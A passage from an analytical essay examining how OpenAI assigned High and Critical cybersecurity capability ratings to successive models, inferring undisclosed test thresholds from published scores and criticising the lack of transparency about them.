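A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex set a record on the professional challenges. OpenAI kept it below High because it performed inconsistently on CVE-Bench. This time, OpenAI didn't say that the professional score had missed its threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex met all three thresholds in February 2026, with the same professional result as GPT-5.2-Codex. Unless OpenAI had lowered the professional threshold, GPT-5.2-Codex must already have met it in December. A low professional result could still have kept a weaker model below High, but the professional results can't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was High and GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't.

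Judging by the published scores, the threshold was probably above 76% and no higher than 88%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed it with 76%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking met it, reportedly with 88%. This range assumes that the 76% in OpenAI's December post is the score from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's card, that the press figure of 88% is right, and that the threshold stayed the same.

The range of possible thresholds for CVE-Bench is much narrower. GPT-5.2-Codex missed the threshold with 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex met it with 90%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex but still met it, according to OpenAI. If its score fell between those of the two Codex models, it succeeded in 90 or 91 of 102 attempts (three at each of 34 challenges), and the threshold was about 88% or 89%. This assumes that OpenAI didn't change the threshold or use different scores internally.

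A difference this small could easily come from luck. If a model had an 87% chance of success on every attempt, it would score 90% or more about one time in five. On another run, GPT-5.2-Codex might have passed CVE-Bench and GPT-5.3-Codex might have failed it.

CVE-Bench may not have been the only test that kept GPT-5.2-Codex from being rated High, however. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53% of the 15 range scenarios that OpenAI used in February, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80%. The range threshold was at most 73% in March, because GPT-5.4 Thinking met it with that score, but it could have been above 53%. In both December and February, though, OpenAI mentioned only consistency when it explained why GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't High. Still, GPT-5.3-Codex's lead on the range is better evidence of a real improvement than its three-point lead on CVE-Bench.

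### High as a precaution

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the safeguards that a High-capability model needs. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had High capability but couldn't rule it out, because the model had met every canary threshold, OpenAI's term for its indicator thresholds on the three tests.

OpenAI said that passing all three tests was not enough to prove High capability, but it still treated a model that passed them as High. That treatment determines the safeguards, which are the consequence that matters to users.

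As a consequence, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of an attack, and kept a record of each account's suspicious behaviour. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep full access. OpenAI could also send some risky requests to a less capable model.

GPT-5.4 Thinking got the same precautionary rating in March for the same reason. It was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, so the rule now affected ordinary ChatGPT users as well as programmers.

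By April the evidence was stronger. OpenAI called GPT-5.5's results on VulnLMP, the search for unknown flaws in real software, "important evidence" that the model had High capability. Irregular thought that GPT-5.5 might remove some existing bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, wording close to the framework's. It also thought the model would significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers, and could assist experts. The professional challenges added little to this case because GPT-5.5 had saturated them.

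VulnLMP was also evidence against a Critical rating, because GPT-5.5 hadn't produced a complete working attack on its own. The model scored 93% on the cyber range, but OpenAI gave more weight to its limited success at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities.

### The professional challenges in later verdicts

In July 2026, the new professional challenges had their own High threshold, and all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded it. OpenAI's table of tests no longer included the cyber range, which left the professional challenges and CVE-Bench as the only two tests listed for High.

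OpenAI used VulnLMP to rule out Critical capability for Sol, the strongest of the three models, then extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna, partly because both had scored lower than Sol on the professional challenges. This inference only requires the challenges to rank the models correctly, whereas a High verdict also depends on the threshold's exact position. The similar ranking on ExploitGym makes the inference seem reasonable.

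OpenAI approached Critical much as it had approached High. It first said it couldn't rule out Critical capability, citing test results and expert assessments, and in September it formally placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. The framework then required safeguards inside the company too, and OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't yet comply. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features.

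### Objections to the thresholds

OpenAI doesn't state the thresholds behind its ratings, which leaves the ratings open to criticism. The blog AI Lab Watch had already asked AI companies to explain how they interpret their test results. Readers have to work out ranges for themselves, as above, and every range assumes that the threshold stayed the same. They also can't tell whether OpenAI chose the CVE-Bench threshold before or after it saw GPT-5.2-Codex's score.

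OpenAI withholds some information about its safeguards because it could help attackers. That reason is hard to apply to a minimum score on public hacking challenges, especially since OpenAI publishes such figures for biology. A better defence of leaving the number out is that the threshold only starts a review and doesn't decide the rating. That would justify a warning beside the number, but it doesn't seem to justify omitting it.

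A threshold also changes meaning when the test changes. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight range scenarios in both December and February, but its score fell from 73% to 53% because OpenAI had added four scenarios that it failed. The same model would have been above a fixed 60% threshold in December and below it in February.

The July 2026 challenges make the problem worse, because OpenAI selected ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High, might therefore miss the High threshold on the new set. That wouldn't necessarily contradict its rating, which was a precaution, but "exceeding the High threshold" would then describe different levels of ability in February and July.

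OpenAI had good reason to replace the saturated challenges, and its Safety Advisory Group had recommended harder tests in November 2025. But the change would be easier to follow if OpenAI reported whether GPT-5.2-Codex, which it rated below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High, meet each new threshold.

OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides the ratings, and a High rating obliges it to add safeguards that can inconvenience customers. It has responded mainly by involving outsiders. Irregular and the British and American government institutes test its models, and in December 2025 it announced an advisory council of security practitioners who would help inform its evaluations and safeguards.

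The first High rating counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. Irregular had found GPT-5.3-Codex no better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the model had solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. OpenAI could have cited those results to justify another rating below High, but it rated the model High. But Irregular and the government institutes don't decide the ratings, so OpenAI could also overrule them if they considered a model more dangerous than OpenAI did.
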